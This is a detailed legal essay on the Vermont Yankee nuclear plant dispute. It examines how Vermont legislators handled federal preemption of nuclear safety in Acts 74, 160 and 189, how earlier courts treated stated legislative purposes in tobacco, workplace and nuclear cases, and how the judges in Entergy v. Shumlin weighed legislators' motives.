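A draft of 26 February called for public discussion of "broader economic, environmental and safety issues". On 2 March James Volz, the Board's chairman, pointed out the mention of safety to the Finance Committee and said that the state was technically preempted from dealing with it. He worried that somebody might later argue that the legislature's decision had really rested on the safety discussion. The committee's chair asked whether members could talk about environmental safety. Volz replied that they could talk about effects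 on the environment. "Okay, let's find another word for safety," said the chair, whom the Vermont news site VTDigger identified as Senator Ann Cummings.

Volz then warned that the draft's reference to public health might cause the same problem if it meant radiation. A senator asked, "We're not supposed to talk about public health?" Volz said it depended on how broad the phrase was. The enacted law dropped "safety issues" from the list of subjects to be studied but kept "public health issues", the phrase Judge Murtha later focused on.

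The chair who said "Let's find another word" may have been telling members to take safety out of the bill, as federal law required, or to keep the subject and change its name. A senator's later remark at the same hearing favours the second reading. After the committee had discussed striking references to safety, the senator said that the legislature should still receive the Board's information on costs and benefits and on "safety questions".

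On 14 March Senator Gander presented the bill to the full Senate for the committee. Gander said that it was "not about the safety of nuclear fission", which was purely the NRC's business, and that senators would not find the word "safety" in it. Gander was right about the NRC's role under federal law, but the word was missing because the committee had decided twelve days earlier to remove it.

The rest of Gander's speech was about electricity. Vermont had two long-term contracts, one with Hydro-Québec until 2020 and one with Entergy until 2012, and Gander doubted that the state could get such terms again. He said it needed "every bit of leverage" it could find. Senator Welch, who had asked the attorney general about the storage exemption in 2004, added that the legislature could decide on "whatever policy reasons" it thought relevant. The bill passed the next day by about three to one.

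The House Natural Resources Committee kept the bill for six weeks and rewrote it so that the legislature would decide before the Board. The Senate had wanted the Board to decide first. A committee member worried that if the Board found the plant economically beneficial, legislators would feel pressure to agree.

The Department's studies were still supposed to come before the vote, which suggests that the change was not an attempt to vote before anyone had tested the economics. The Department, which answered to a governor who favoured the plant, also told the committee that it thought the new sequence was important.

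The House passed its version on 27 April by 130 votes to 0. The Senate accepted it, and Governor Douglas signed it on 18 May. Entergy's lobbyist had opposed the bill at the first hearing, but after it passed, the company commended the legislature for dealing with Vermont's future energy supplies. This suggests that not everyone understood Act 160 as a plan to close a dangerous plant. Many members who liked Vermont Yankee evidently voted for the bill to have a say in the plant's future.

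### Who said what

The recordings for Act 160, which run about 35 hours, include advice about preemption, most of it from people who had no vote, such as Volz and officials of the Department. A law professor who had once chaired the Board told the Finance Committee that the state was preempted on radiological safety and had to decide on other grounds, such as aesthetics, finance or the reliability of the electric grid. Like the warnings at the Act 74 hearings, this advice is not evidence of a forbidden purpose.

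Tim Nulty, an expert from the Vermont State Nuclear Advisory Panel, went further at the first hearing. He argued that the extra output, the casks and the renewal should be considered together, but that the Board could not do so because it was "not allowed to think about safety". He said the NRC treated safety as "an on off situation", but a plant could pass the NRC's test and still carry some risk, for which the state might want compensation. According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, the committee chair told Nulty to keep to economic risks, and Nulty answered that safety problems had economic implications too.

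Nulty was right about that, and one senator drew a conclusion about the electricity supply rather than health. The senator said the NRC might call a plant safe because it could be shut down before anyone was hurt, and added, "But once that happens, the electricity is gone." A state is allowed to worry about losing its electricity. Nulty's argument about compensation is closer to a safety motive, because a state must decide that a radiation risk exists before it can charge for it.

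Legislators themselves talked about avoiding the word "safety". On 28 February a senator told the law professor that only the federal government could think about safety and that "we carefully don't use that word here". The professor remarked that the word was somewhere in the draft. The senator then said that "these really are about safety issues, in a lot of cases" and asked whether this would "mess things up". In the House committee a month later, one representative mentioned the casks as a safety measure, and another interrupted to say that "we don't say safety" when discussing Vermont Yankee in that room.

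The representative who interrupted may simply have been following legal advice. The senator, who named the concern that the careful wording left out, is much harder to defend.

Several senators said openly that they wanted to consider safety. One asked for studies on "health and safety and economics", and another thought the legislature should have a right to look at such evidence. The strongest statements came on 22 March from a senator who asked the Finance Committee whether Vermont wanted "another 40 years worth of radioactive materials". Later that day the same senator told the House committee that an accident at a nuclear plant would be far worse than a windmill breaking a blade, citing Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The senator said that because of the potential for such an accident, the legislature had felt that this was "a public policy decision that they needed to make".

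This comes close to a direct explanation of why the legislature took the decision away from the Board. The speaker was a senator describing a bill the Senate had already passed, and the audience was the committee about to write the final version.

In a more famous remark, at the hearing on 2 March, a senator asked whether federal authorities would overturn the committee's work "because it's based on safety", and added, "That's all it's going to be based on." The Second Circuit quoted these words without what came before them. In the fuller version that Judge Murtha printed, the senator first said that if members based the law on what they heard from constituents, most of it would be about safety. The senator was therefore talking primarily about voters' reasons. Legislators often act on their voters' reasons, so the remark still counts against Vermont, but it does not quite amount to an admission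 that safety was the committee's only aim.

Legislators also talked a good deal about price. One senator complained that Entergy could win its renewal with "absolutely no requirement" to sell Vermont any power. Another suggested making approval depend on a contract that was good for Vermont's ratepayers, and a third asked how much public good there could be in a plant whose electricity the state could not buy. A representative said that without enough power at a good price, there was no reason to have the plant in the region.

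These remarks support Vermont's claim that the Act was about energy, but they only partly explain it. Volz told the House committee that the Board already had to find an economic benefit before it could grant a certificate, so price alone was no reason to bypass the Board. The legislature could bargain harder because it could refuse without giving reasons, and some senators plainly wanted it to. It could also consider things the Board could not. One speaker said legislators could take up a "broader range" of issues and mentioned "three-headed turtles and sterile sheep".

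These statements are easier to classify by motive than the legislators who made them, because some legislators also raised other concerns. The senator who compared reactors with windmills said within minutes that he or she also wanted "some bargaining leverage". Cummings, who had asked for another word for safety, told the Senate during the floor debate that the Board would be studying "the economic impacts on the state". Both may have meant everything they said. Most of the open talk about safety came from senators, although the House wrote the final text. Representatives said less about safety in the House committee, and there is no recording of the House floor debate. The closest anyone in the committee came to stating a safety motive was on 20 April, when a legislator said the public process should look at "all risks, not just how much the power is going to cost".

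### The safety assessment that changed its name

In January 2008 Senators Shumlin and White introduced S.269, "An Act Relating to an Independent Safety Assessment of the Vermont Nuclear Facility". It would have made the plant's owners pay for the assessment and publish it. The sponsors seem to have expected a legal challenge, because the bill would have turned the requirement into a request if a court held that Vermont had no authority to require a safety assessment.

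On 26 February Volz gave the Finance Committee much the same advice as in 2006, saying that legislators could consider safety for its effect on reliability or economic benefit, but could not judge whether anything was safe. The next day the legislature's chief counsel announced a new title and some "editorial changes", such as "deleting the word safety and putting the word emergency". Judge Murtha compared the drafts from before and after this advice and found that in most places "safety" had either disappeared or become "operating", "operational" or "emergency", and that the substance had hardly changed.

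The bill went to the Senate floor under a new number, S.364, as a "Comprehensive Vertical Audit and Reliability Assessment". A senator told the House Natural Resources Committee that the governor and Vermont's members of Congress had asked for a safety assessment, and that this bill defined one. "And we talk about a reliability assessment because safety is not within our purview," the senator added.

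On 25 March the Department's director of public advocacy briefed the House committee in a presentation called "Preemption from 50,000 Feet". The director told members to "be careful about the record you're making" and said that reliability was something they could talk about "where maybe safety is not". Volz had advised legislators on what the law should do, urging them to make sure that the bill was properly focused on reliability, whereas the director was telling them how to talk about it, with a future reader in mind.

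The briefing did not work very well. In April a representative said of the bill's new name, "I think we were doing that in an effort to avoid safety language." When the House passed the bill on 25 April, another representative had the official journal record praise for the committee for putting "the safety and well being of Vermonters before anything else". When Governor Douglas signed the bill in June, he called the plant's "safe and reliable operation" a top priority and said that the state's part in the inspection would add to the NRC's own process for examining safety (Vermont Business Magazine, *Governor Douglas Signs Vermont Yankee Comprehensive Assessment Bill*, 2008).

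Act 189 ordered an inspection of seven systems, including the emergency, cooling and primary containment systems, under a panel of outside experts. The Department hired Nuclear Safety Associates, whose 300-page report of December 2008 concluded that the plant was "operated reliably". The panel agreed that the plant could remain reliable after 2012 if Entergy followed the recommendations.

A reasonable defence of all this is that reliability and safety overlap, since a reactor with a faulty cooling system will soon stop producing electricity. Peter Bradford, a former NRC member who sat on the panel, testified that the inspection had gathered information about safety-related systems but had drawn no conclusions about safety. Bruce Hinkley, a consultant who had helped manage the inspection for the state, said that it covered some equipment the NRC would not normally have reviewed.

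The choice of equipment weakens this defence. An inspection that was really about whether the plant could keep producing power would surely have started with the turbine and generator, which turn the reactor's steam into electricity. Hinkley agreed that a failure there would affect reliability and not safety, and Entergy's chief nuclear officer called them the most critical equipment for reliability after the reactor. The inspectors did not review them. Hinkley conceded that every system they did review, apart from the transformer and switchyard, was at least partly related to safety.

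The Act also required the inspectors to examine any underground pipes that carried radioactive material, a strange thing to single out in a study of reliability. They were told there were none and looked at other buried pipes instead. The tritium leak was discovered about a year after their report.

No court ruled on Act 189's validity. By the time of the trial the inspection was over, and Vermont had no plans to recall the panel. A federal court can only order state officials to change what they do in future, so it could not undo the inspection. Entergy argued that the dispute was not over because Act 160 required the Board to take the study into account. Judge Murtha had just struck down Act 160, so that argument failed and the challenge was moot. Neither side appealed on this point.

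## Earlier laws whose stated purpose courts refused to accept

Acts 74 and 160 stated lawful aims in their text, such as a more diverse and cheaper power supply. The judges in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin* looked beyond those aims, relying on earlier cases about hazardous-waste workers, cigarette advertisements, an emergency drill and a store for spent nuclear fuel. In each case, a court had refused to accept a government's stated reason for passing a law. Those courts had seldom needed statements from hearings and relied mostly on the law's wording and effects, or on the government's failure to offer any other reason.

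### Lawful aims and forbidden effects

The Supreme Court stated the rule most broadly in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992). Illinois required training, testing and licensing for workers at hazardous-waste sites. Under the federal Occupational Safety and Health Act, a state may regulate a workplace hazard that already has a federal standard only if federal officials have approved the state's plan, and Illinois had no approved plan. The state argued that its law protected the public as well as the workers.

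The Court still found the law preempted. It held that a state law's purpose and its actual effect both count, and that a state cannot escape preemption by naming a purpose "other than (or in addition to)" the forbidden one. It took its reasoning from *Perez v. Campbell* (1971). Arizona suspended the driving licences of people who had not paid damages for an accident, even when bankruptcy had cancelled the debt, and defended this as a road safety measure. The Court replied that if another purpose were enough, legislatures could "nullify nearly all unwanted federal legislation" by publishing a committee report that named one.

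Twelve years later, in *Pacific Gas*, the Court accepted a purpose it found in a committee report. The two decisions can be reconciled because Arizona's law undid what federal bankruptcy law had done, regardless of what the state's legislators intended, whereas the issue in *Pacific Gas* was the moratorium's purpose.

*Gade* and *Perez* establish that a good purpose does not save a law with a forbidden effect. Entergy needed something closer to the converse, that a bad purpose can invalidate a law whose wording and effect might otherwise be lawful. Neither case establishes that rule, so for nuclear safety it has to come from *Pacific Gas* and *English*, which made motive part of the definition of the federal field.

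### New York City's cigarette advertising laws

The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act expressly preempts any state or local rule "based on smoking and health" that is made "with respect to" advertising or promoting cigarettes whose packets carry the federal warnings. Congress wanted one national set of warnings to avoid a confusing mixture of local ones.

The Second Circuit's *Vango Media, Inc. v. City of New York* (1994) concerned a 1992 city ordinance that required anyone displaying tobacco advertisements on certain city-licensed property, including taxis, to pay for and display one public health message for every four tobacco advertisements. Vango Media sold advertising space on top of about 1,600 taxis, and 82 percent of its paid advertisements were for cigarettes.

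The city argued that it had based the ordinance on economic costs, citing the fourth paragraph of the ordinance's findings, which described what smoking cost taxpayers in health care and lost productivity. But that paragraph opened by mentioning the "grave dangers" of tobacco to residents' health, and the first two paragraphs were about those dangers. The Second Circuit read the findings as a whole and concluded that health was the primary aim and cost a secondary one. It found confirmation in the ordinance's effect, which was to teach people that smoking was dangerous. The court struck down the requirement as it applied to Vango and similar companies, without relying on anything a council member had said.

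Judge Richard Cardamone added that almost every matter of public concern has some economic impact, and that this does not displace a government's main interest in the matter. His point clearly holds for the taxi ordinance. It is harder to apply to nuclear plants, where the same spent fuel can create both the cost of a shutdown and the danger of a leak. California, whose committee had put economics first, won in *Pacific Gas* with an economic argument of this kind. New York's council, by contrast, had put health first.

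The city drafted its next attempt more carefully. The ordinance that the Second Circuit reviewed in *Greater New York Metropolitan Food Council, Inc. v. Giuliani* (1999) banned most outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools, playgrounds, day care centres, amusement arcades and youth centres. It also banned indoor advertisements visible from the street. A shop in these areas could put up one "tombstone" sign, as the lawyers called it, near its entrance. The sign had to be black and white, with no pictures, and read "TOBACCO PRODUCTS SOLD HERE".

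The ordinance's declaration of intent gave its purpose as strengthening enforcement of the laws against selling tobacco to children. The city therefore argued that the whole ordinance concerned law enforcement, not health. Judge Joseph McLaughlin called this "sophistry". He wrote that the council had recited a law enforcement goal "while scrupulously avoiding any mention of the word 'health'", and that this recital could not determine the result.

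McLaughlin agreed with the trial judge that the legislative history was "replete" with references to health, and gave examples in a footnote. The council's Health Committee had held the meetings on the ordinance, and the first speaker at the first meeting supported it because "children's lives are at risk". Peter Vallone, the council's Speaker and the ordinance's main sponsor, described the risks of smoking and said "the health and safety of our kids just can't wait". Another member said, "it is a health issue, period."

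Of the tobacco and workplace cases, this one is the most like Vermont's, because the drafters left a word out and the legislators used it anyway. But the court also had other evidence, since in the ordinance itself the city complained of advertisements that made smoking look "safe and healthful". The court also reasoned that the laws against selling tobacco to children are themselves health laws, so a measure to enforce them promotes health too. That argument doesn't depend on anything said at the hearings, and the city would very probably have lost on this point even without a record of them.

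The Second Circuit struck down only the tombstone rule, because it dictated what an advertisement could look like. The court let the 1,000-foot limits stand, even though they had the same health purpose. It compared them to zoning and held that they were not rules "with respect to" advertising in the sense Congress meant.

The Supreme Court undid that second holding in *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), when it held that the federal clause preempted Massachusetts's limits on cigarette advertising near schools and playgrounds and rejected the distinction between an advertisement's content and its location. When the judges in the Vermont case quoted the 1999 opinion, they marked it as abrogated, or set aside, "on other grounds". *Lorillard* left the opinion's treatment of purpose standing and if anything supported it. Massachusetts had also argued that its concern was children's exposure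 to advertisements and not health, and the Supreme Court thought the two concerns were intertwined. The taxi decision survived too, and the Second Circuit still relied on it in *23-34 94th St. Grocery Corp. v. New York City Board of Health* (2012), a case about anti-smoking signs in shops.

### From an express clause to an implied field

In the tobacco cases, judges asked about purpose because Congress had put the words "based on smoking and health" into the statute. The Atomic Energy Act has no clause forbidding states to close a reactor for safety reasons. Its closest provision, the 1959 savings clause, distinguishes state rules by purpose but doesn't itself prohibit any. Judge Susan Carney, concurring in *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, thought the decisive words were the Supreme Court's phrase "grounded in safety concerns", not anything Congress had enacted.

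The tobacco cases' point about evidence applies well enough outside tobacco law. If a law's validity depends on its purpose, a court that always accepts the official purpose lets the government decide its own case, whether Congress wrote the purpose test or the Supreme Court inferred it.

Other parts of the reasoning carry over less easily. "Based on smoking and health" can describe a rule's subject, which a court can identify without asking what legislators were thinking. A compulsory health warning on a taxi is based on smoking and health even if every council member voted for it to save money. Radiation is not the subject of a law that moves a decision from a utility board to a legislature in the same way, so a court that leaves out what legislators said has much less evidence to consider.

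The tobacco clause also applies only to state rules about advertising or promotion, so a health purpose alone never makes a law invalid under it. A city can ban smoking in public buildings, or the sale of cigarettes to minors, for openly stated health reasons, and the Senate committee that handled the 1969 version of the clause said so.

A state nuclear law may be preempted because of its purpose alone. The Department of Justice's 2005 Supreme Court brief, *Nielson v. Private Fuel Storage*, argued that state laws based on nuclear safety concerns are preempted "without the need to demonstrate their effect". A judge who misjudges motive under the tobacco clause can at worst strike down an advertising rule, but the same mistake about a reactor could deprive a state of a decision that it was entitled to make for other reasons. This seems a good reason to require stronger evidence of motive in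 nuclear cases. The tobacco opinions don't help much in deciding how strong that evidence should be, because those courts could also rely on the laws' text and effect.

### The emergency drill on Long Island

The Vermont judges cited two decisions in particular for the use of legislative history in nuclear cases. The earlier was the Eastern District of New York's *Long Island Lighting Co. v. County of Suffolk* (1986). The company had built a reactor at Shoreham for about $4.5 billion but could not run it at full power without an emergency plan that satisfied the NRC. Suffolk County had worked on such a plan for years. In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island had changed opinion about nuclear power, the county legislature resolved that no plan could protect residents and stopped taking part in the planning. The next year it called for the plant to be abandoned.

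The company wrote its own plan, and federal officials scheduled an exercise to test it on 13 February 1986. On 23 December 1985 the county legislature passed Local Law 2-86. The law made it a crime to take part in an emergency exercise in which anyone simulated the role of a county official, if the legislature had disapproved of the simulation. The penalty was up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. The law covered natural as well as man-made disasters, and its stated purpose was to stop outsiders from usurping the county's police powers.

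Judge Leonard Wexler blocked the law three days before the exercise. His first reason was that the NRC needed the exercise to decide whether the plan was adequate, and the county was threatening to arrest the participants. His second reason, which concerned motive, was that the county had offered no "non-safety rationale". Neither the resolution that adopted the law nor the later notice of disapproval mentioned economics, and Wexler saw the law as continuing the county's declared opposition to Shoreham on safety grounds.

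Wexler's evidence of motive was a series of formal resolutions, which are better evidence than remarks at a hearing because the legislature voted for them as a body. Even so, he dismissed the stated purpose rather quickly. Protecting police powers is a reason other than radiation, and the county had not made up the problem. A year earlier, a New York court had ruled that the company, as a private corporation, had no authority to perform the governmental functions in its plan. Wexler gave that ruling little weight because it rested on state law. He had a better answer available, since federal officials had assured the county in writing that nobody would actually perform a county function during the exercise. He was also ruling in a hurry on a request for a preliminary injunction, and had to find only that the company was likely to win.

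The county had won an earlier case despite the same safety motive. *Citizens for an Orderly Energy Policy v. County of Suffolk* (1985) challenged the 1983 resolution, in which the county openly refused to help with emergency planning because it thought residents could not be protected. Judge Frank Altimari upheld the refusal, and the Second Circuit affirmed in 1987. Congress had foreseen that local governments might not take part and had let the NRC license plants without them, so the choice was the county's and its safety motive did not matter. The Eastern District of New York explained the difference in 1986, saying that a county could have "any reason or no reason" for refusing to plan, but could not obstruct the NRC's inquiry for a safety reason.

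### Utah's laws against a nuclear waste site

The other nuclear precedent, *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson*, came from Utah. Private Fuel Storage, a group of electric utilities, wanted to store spent fuel on the Skull Valley Band's land until the federal government opened a permanent repository. It began seeking a federal licence in 1997. Between 1998 and 2001 Utah passed a series of laws that would have made the project extremely expensive or impossible. In 2004 the Tenth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that federal law preempted the provisions that Utah defended on appeal.

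Courts struck down most of these laws without relying on the hearings. Utah required a state licence for the site, with a $5 million initial fee and a bond of at least $2 billion. To get the licence, the company had to satisfy a state agency that the waste would not increase illness or deaths, which is explicitly radiological safety regulation. Another law required each county either to ban the waste or to adopt a land use plan with measures to "guarantee the health and safety of the citizens of the state". The Tenth Circuit found the safety purpose in that text and noted that Utah had offered no evidence of another reason for letting counties impose a ban.

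The court struck down two financial provisions because they conflicted with federal aims. One made the operator pay the state at least 75 percent of its "unfunded potential liability", an estimate of what an accident might cost beyond the available cover. The NRC's licensing board was already deciding how much insurance the site should carry, so the judges did not need to find a motive. The other provision removed limited liability, the rule that shareholders do not normally answer for a company's debts. The court held that this upset the balance Congress had struck between encouraging nuclear power and compensating victims. It also observed that the reasons for the provision were about radiation, but it took those reasons from Utah's brief. There, the state's lawyers said the legislature knew that such a project "would create risks of an almost unfathomable magnitude".

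Legislators' statements mattered most for the rules on roads and railways. Utah made the only road to the site a state highway, which took control of it away from the county. It also required the governor and the legislature to agree before anyone could resolve a dispute over a railway crossing for a spent fuel site. Utah argued, much as Vermont did later, that it had only moved decisions from one public body to another. The court countered by citing the legislator who sponsored the road provisions, who had described them as a "moat" around the site.

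The remark shows that the sponsor wanted to keep the waste out, but not why. A legislator might want that to protect property values. As the Department of Justice described the ruling, the evidence of concern about health and safety came from other legislative history, and Utah did not dispute that this was the purpose. As a second ground, the court held that cutting off access to the site would directly and substantially affect the operators' decisions about radiological safety.

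The Department of Justice advised the Supreme Court not to hear Utah's appeal, and the Court declined to hear it. In its brief, the Department contrasted Utah's laws with an erosion ordinance in West Chicago, Illinois, which had survived a challenge from a chemical company because it was "radiation neutral". The Department also said that Utah could pass narrower laws if they did not address radiation hazards or undermine the NRC. Even the road provisions are a limited precedent for deciding a case on what legislators said, because Utah had admitted the purpose that its sponsor's remark helped to prove, while Vermont denied that radiological safety was the reason for its laws.

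## How the courts weighed the Vermont record

Because Vermont denied that Acts 74 and 160 were about nuclear safety, two courts had to infer the legislature's motive. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee, LLC v. Shumlin*, Judge Christopher Droney of the Second Circuit began with the text of each law and what it let the legislature do. He then considered whether the law could achieve its stated aims, what the recordings showed, and how much forbidden motive invalidates a law. Judge Murtha of the U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont had reached the same result nineteen months earlier, but spent less time on whether the aims made sense and more on how to weigh mixed motives.

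### What the laws let the legislature do

Entergy brought a facial challenge, which contests the laws themselves rather than a particular decision made under them. Such a challenge normally fails if the law has plenty of legitimate uses. Act 160 seemed to have some, since legislators could use it to refuse a plant whose power cost too much. Droney answered that a moratorium passed out of concern about radiation has no legitimate uses, because that motive puts the whole law in the field reserved for federal regulation.

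He also had a practical reason not to wait, since Entergy would have nothing to appeal if the legislature let the certificate lapse.

This is a good reason to examine the law early, but it shifts the question to whether a later legislature would close the plant out of fear of radiation. The recordings could only show why the legislators of 2005 and 2006 had wanted the power to decide. A senator might have voted for Act 160 because of Chernobyl, and later senators might have used it to bargain over price.

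Murtha saw the same danger, but he disagreed with Entergy's argument that a forbidden purpose was enough to invalidate a law. He thought that precedent and "logic" also required a forbidden effect. He found one in Act 160's text, which let the legislature close the plant by taking no action, for any reason, "permissible or impermissible under federal law". But he added that this was a problem "if, and only if," the legislature had a forbidden purpose in mind.

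With that qualification, the effect requirement did little to protect Act 160. Any law that lets a legislature close a reactor without giving reasons would satisfy it, so purpose still decided the case. The requirement mattered more for Act 74. Murtha at first struck down only the vote on fuel produced after March 2012, because no other provision Entergy was still challenging had both the purpose and the effect. Droney quoted the rule that courts must consider purpose and effect together, but he used effect mainly to test whether Vermont's stated reasons were believable.

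Both judges also pointed to the studies of "public health issues" that Act 160 required. Vermont replied in its second brief on appeal, *Brief of Cross-Appellees and Reply Brief of Appellants* (2012), that studying a problem is not regulating it. Entergy pointed out in its *Reply Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees-Cross-Appellants* (2012) that the Act required the Board to consider the studies when it ruled on the plant. The studies were therefore not only for information. But the phrase was a small part of a law that was mostly about who decides, and neither judge relied on it alone.

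### Why the merchant generator mattered

Act 160 gave two main reasons for involving the legislature. Vermont wanted a more diverse power supply with more renewable energy, and to find cheaper alternatives to Vermont Yankee. Droney accepted that neither aim necessarily intruded on radiological safety, but he rejected both because he did not see how closing the plant would serve them.

His argument depends on how the electricity business had changed since *Pacific Gas*. In the 1970s, a single regulated utility usually generated an area's power, transmitted it and sold it to local customers, who had no other supplier and bore the cost of an expensive reactor.

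Congress began to open the electricity business to competition in 1978, when it required utilities to buy power from certain independent producers. A 1992 law let the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission order utilities to carry other companies' electricity on their lines, and in 1996 the commission made this a general requirement. Many utilities then sold their power stations. The new owners, like Entergy, sold electricity wholesale across state lines, and local utilities could choose among them.

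If Vermont Yankee raised its prices, Vermont's utilities could buy electricity elsewhere. Closing the plant would not give them access to any cheaper supplier that they did not already have. This seems right, and Vermont's own evidence strengthens the point. Its energy planning expert testified that the plant was so large that it pushed prices down. If so, closing it would have tended to make electricity more expensive.

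The expert gave that testimony in support of the other aim, renewable energy. Vermont argued that a large source of cheap power discouraged people from building alternatives, and that closing the plant would "free up" room in the market. Droney replied that the state could already order its utilities to build renewable generators or buy renewable power, including from other states. He also noted that in 2011 Vermont had let its utilities buy power from Seabrook, a nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which seemed inconsistent with an aim of moving away from nuclear energy.

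Droney's reply does not fully meet the argument. He showed that Vermont's utilities could buy renewable power from many places, but Vermont claimed it wanted more renewable generators inside the state, and that developers were less likely to build them while Vermont Yankee kept prices low. A utility's freedom to buy wind power elsewhere does not make a wind farm in Vermont more profitable. The Seabrook contract was also weak evidence about 2006 because, as the State of Vermont pointed out, the utility signed it five years after Act 160 and it covered only about 5 percent of the state's supply.

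Entergy pointed out, more convincingly, that the expert had admitted he did not know whether any legislator had this theory in mind. Vermont had also been willing to let the plant keep running if Entergy sold its power to local utilities below the market price, which was unlikely to encourage anyone to build a wind farm. The theory about developers was a respectable reason for closing Vermont Yankee, but it looks more like something an economist worked out for the trial than the legislators' actual motive.

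Vermont also objected that a state's authority over a business does not depend on whether its residents buy the product, noting that states regulate companies that make submarines and aircraft carriers. That is correct, but Entergy did not need to claim otherwise. A merchant plant still needs state permission, which a state may refuse for many reasons. The plant's merchant status mattered only because it made the two reasons Vermont relied on harder to believe.

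### Who would pay for the waste

Vermont's third economic argument was that its taxpayers might have to pay for the spent fuel if Entergy went bankrupt or walked away. Federal officials had abandoned the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, so the fuel might stay in Vernon indefinitely.

Droney gave this argument "little weight". Since 1988 the NRC had required nuclear plant owners to set aside money in a separate fund for decommissioning (dismantling a plant and cleaning up the site) and to report on it periodically. He quoted another court's statement that owners may not spend decommissioning money on other things, "such as [spent nuclear fuel] storage".

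He evidently meant to show that the money was secure, but the quotation supports Vermont's fear. The state was worried about the cost of looking after spent fuel for decades, and a fund that the owner may not use for that purpose gives no assurance that anyone will pay it. Entergy, however, said that it paid for storage out of the plant's ordinary budget while the reactor ran and from the decommissioning fund afterwards. It said that the federal government would reimburse most of the cost as damages for failing to collect the fuel, and that it had already recovered more than $39 million. It also said that Vermont had not raised the point at trial.

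If Entergy was right about the fund, the risk to taxpayers was smaller, though it did not disappear. Either way, this was the reason most like the one the Supreme Court had accepted from California, and it did not depend on who bought the electricity. But closing the plant would only stop the pile of fuel from growing. The existing fuel would stay, and Entergy would lose the income that was paying for its storage. A state worried about abandonment might sensibly have demanded a larger guarantee from Entergy instead. Still, it was not absurd for a legislature to want to consider these costs before allowing another twenty years of waste, and Droney dismissed the concern too quickly.

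A more general problem with using implausibility as evidence is that a bad argument can be sincere. Vermont told Murtha that if legislators had misunderstood what a merchant generator was, their mistake did not mean they had another motive. Murtha answered that a "genuinely held invalid purpose" could not save a law whose primary motive was forbidden. That may be so, but it assumes the primary motive is already known. Where the motive is still in dispute, the question is whether legislators believed their economic reasons, and an economist's opinion that those reasons were wrong is only limited evidence that legislators did not believe them.

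### How the two judges heard the recordings

Murtha divided the references to safety into two kinds. Some showed "responsible recognition" that federal law barred Vermont from regulating radiological safety, and he did not count these against the state. Others showed that legislators thought the plant was dangerous, or wanted to be able to act on their constituents' fear of it. After listening to the main recordings in context, he concluded that the second kind clearly outweighed the first.

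The division is sensible, and his examples show how small the difference between the two groups could be. He classed a discussion about striking references to safety from the bill as responsible, but classed the committee chair's remark at the same hearing, "let's find another word for safety", as incriminating.

Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and Droney largely adopted Murtha's without going through all the recordings again. But he took a harsher view of the legal advice legislators had received. He saw officials who knew about the preemption problem and "disguised their comments accordingly", whereas Murtha had seen some responsible caution. Droney described a "consistent effort" by those responsible for Act 160 to "obfuscate the record", and said that witnesses, legislators and regulators "were obviously coached".

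The State of Vermont said that the recordings showed legislators "learning, not being coached". Much of the evidence fits either description, because a committee trying to obey the law and one pretending to would both talk about money. Droney's reading fits the remark of a senator who said that the issues avoided by careful wording really were about safety, but not the law professor's correct advice about preemption, which Droney quoted in the same passage.

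Droney was also less careful than Murtha about who was speaking. Murtha stated the usual rule that witnesses' remarks at hearings carry "little weight" as evidence of legislative intent. Droney relied on the concerns of "both state legislators and regulators", and his examples include the Board's chairman, an official of the Department, and Tim Nulty of the nuclear advisory panel, none of whom had a vote. If anything, the chairman had reason to resist the bill, because it took a decision away from his own Board.

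A witness's words can still matter if legislators take them up. Nulty said that Vermont might demand compensation for the risk of an accident, and senators later talked about leverage over Entergy, so his remark may help to explain theirs. But a judge has to show that connection. Otherwise, a state could lose a law because of something an outsider said to a committee that was not persuaded. The case against Vermont did not need this evidence, because some senators spoke openly about radioactive materials and nuclear accidents, and their statements were better evidence of their motives than any official's.

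### How much forbidden motive is enough

Few laws have a single purpose, so both courts needed a rule for mixed motives. Murtha applied two. Under the first, which he drew from the tobacco and workplace safety cases, a law is preempted if the forbidden purpose was a primary motive, even if there were others. He concluded that there was "overwhelming evidence" that concern about radiation was a primary motive for Act 160, and that it was the primary motive for Act 74.

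The second was a but-for test, which Entergy had proposed as an alternative more favourable to the state. The Supreme Court had used it in 1977 in a case about whether a village had refused a zoning request for racial reasons, and in another about retaliation for protected speech. The challenger must first show that a forbidden motive played some part in the decision. The government must then show that it would have made the same decision anyway. A law passed for mixed motives can survive if the lawful motives would have been enough on their own.

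Murtha found too little evidence that Vermont would have passed either disputed provision without the concern about radiation. For Act 160, the main obstacle to this finding was price, which legislators had discussed often. He treated price as a safety issue too, reasoning that legislators wanted cheap power from Entergy as compensation for the risk of having the plant in Vermont.

Nulty had suggested something like that. But in the main exchanges that Murtha cited, senators wanted leverage to make Entergy sell electricity to Vermont, and did not say they were seeking compensation for danger. The best support for his reading came in 2009, when the Department's planning director told the Board that customers should get favourably priced power in return for accepting "risks that are unique to a nuclear facility". An official's view in 2009 is weak evidence of what senators wanted in 2006.

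Murtha's treatment of price also fits poorly with his interstate commerce ruling, in which he found that Vermont was unlawfully demanding an economic benefit for its own residents. Legislators could have wanted cheap power both for its own sake and as payment for risk. If so, some of their interest in price was purely economic, and he should have counted that interest in Vermont's favor.

The burden of proof probably decided the matter. The House had passed Act 160 without a dissenting vote, and most members left no recorded reason, so nobody could show with much confidence how they would have voted if the legislature had never considered radiation. With so little evidence, the side that had to prove the point would lose. The State of Vermont objected that a company claiming preemption must prove its case, and that the Supreme Court had not shifted the burden to California in *Pacific Gas*.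 New York and other states supported Vermont on this point.

Droney agreed with Murtha that safety was the legislature's primary purpose. He also acknowledged that many legislators probably had lawful concerns and that moving a decision from a board to a legislature is not in itself preempted. He did not choose a test for weighing one motive against another, and he acknowledged that *Pacific Gas* is unclear on this point. In that opinion, the Supreme Court said in one sentence that a ban "for safety reasons" is preempted, but in another it looked for "a non-safety rationale", as if one might be enough to save the law.

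Droney was sure only that he did not have to find that safety was the sole purpose. He quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark, from a dissent sceptical of judging laws by legislators' motives, that to look for a legislature's sole purpose is "probably to look for something that does not exist". Droney then held that a record so full of references to radiological safety "meets any conceivable standard".

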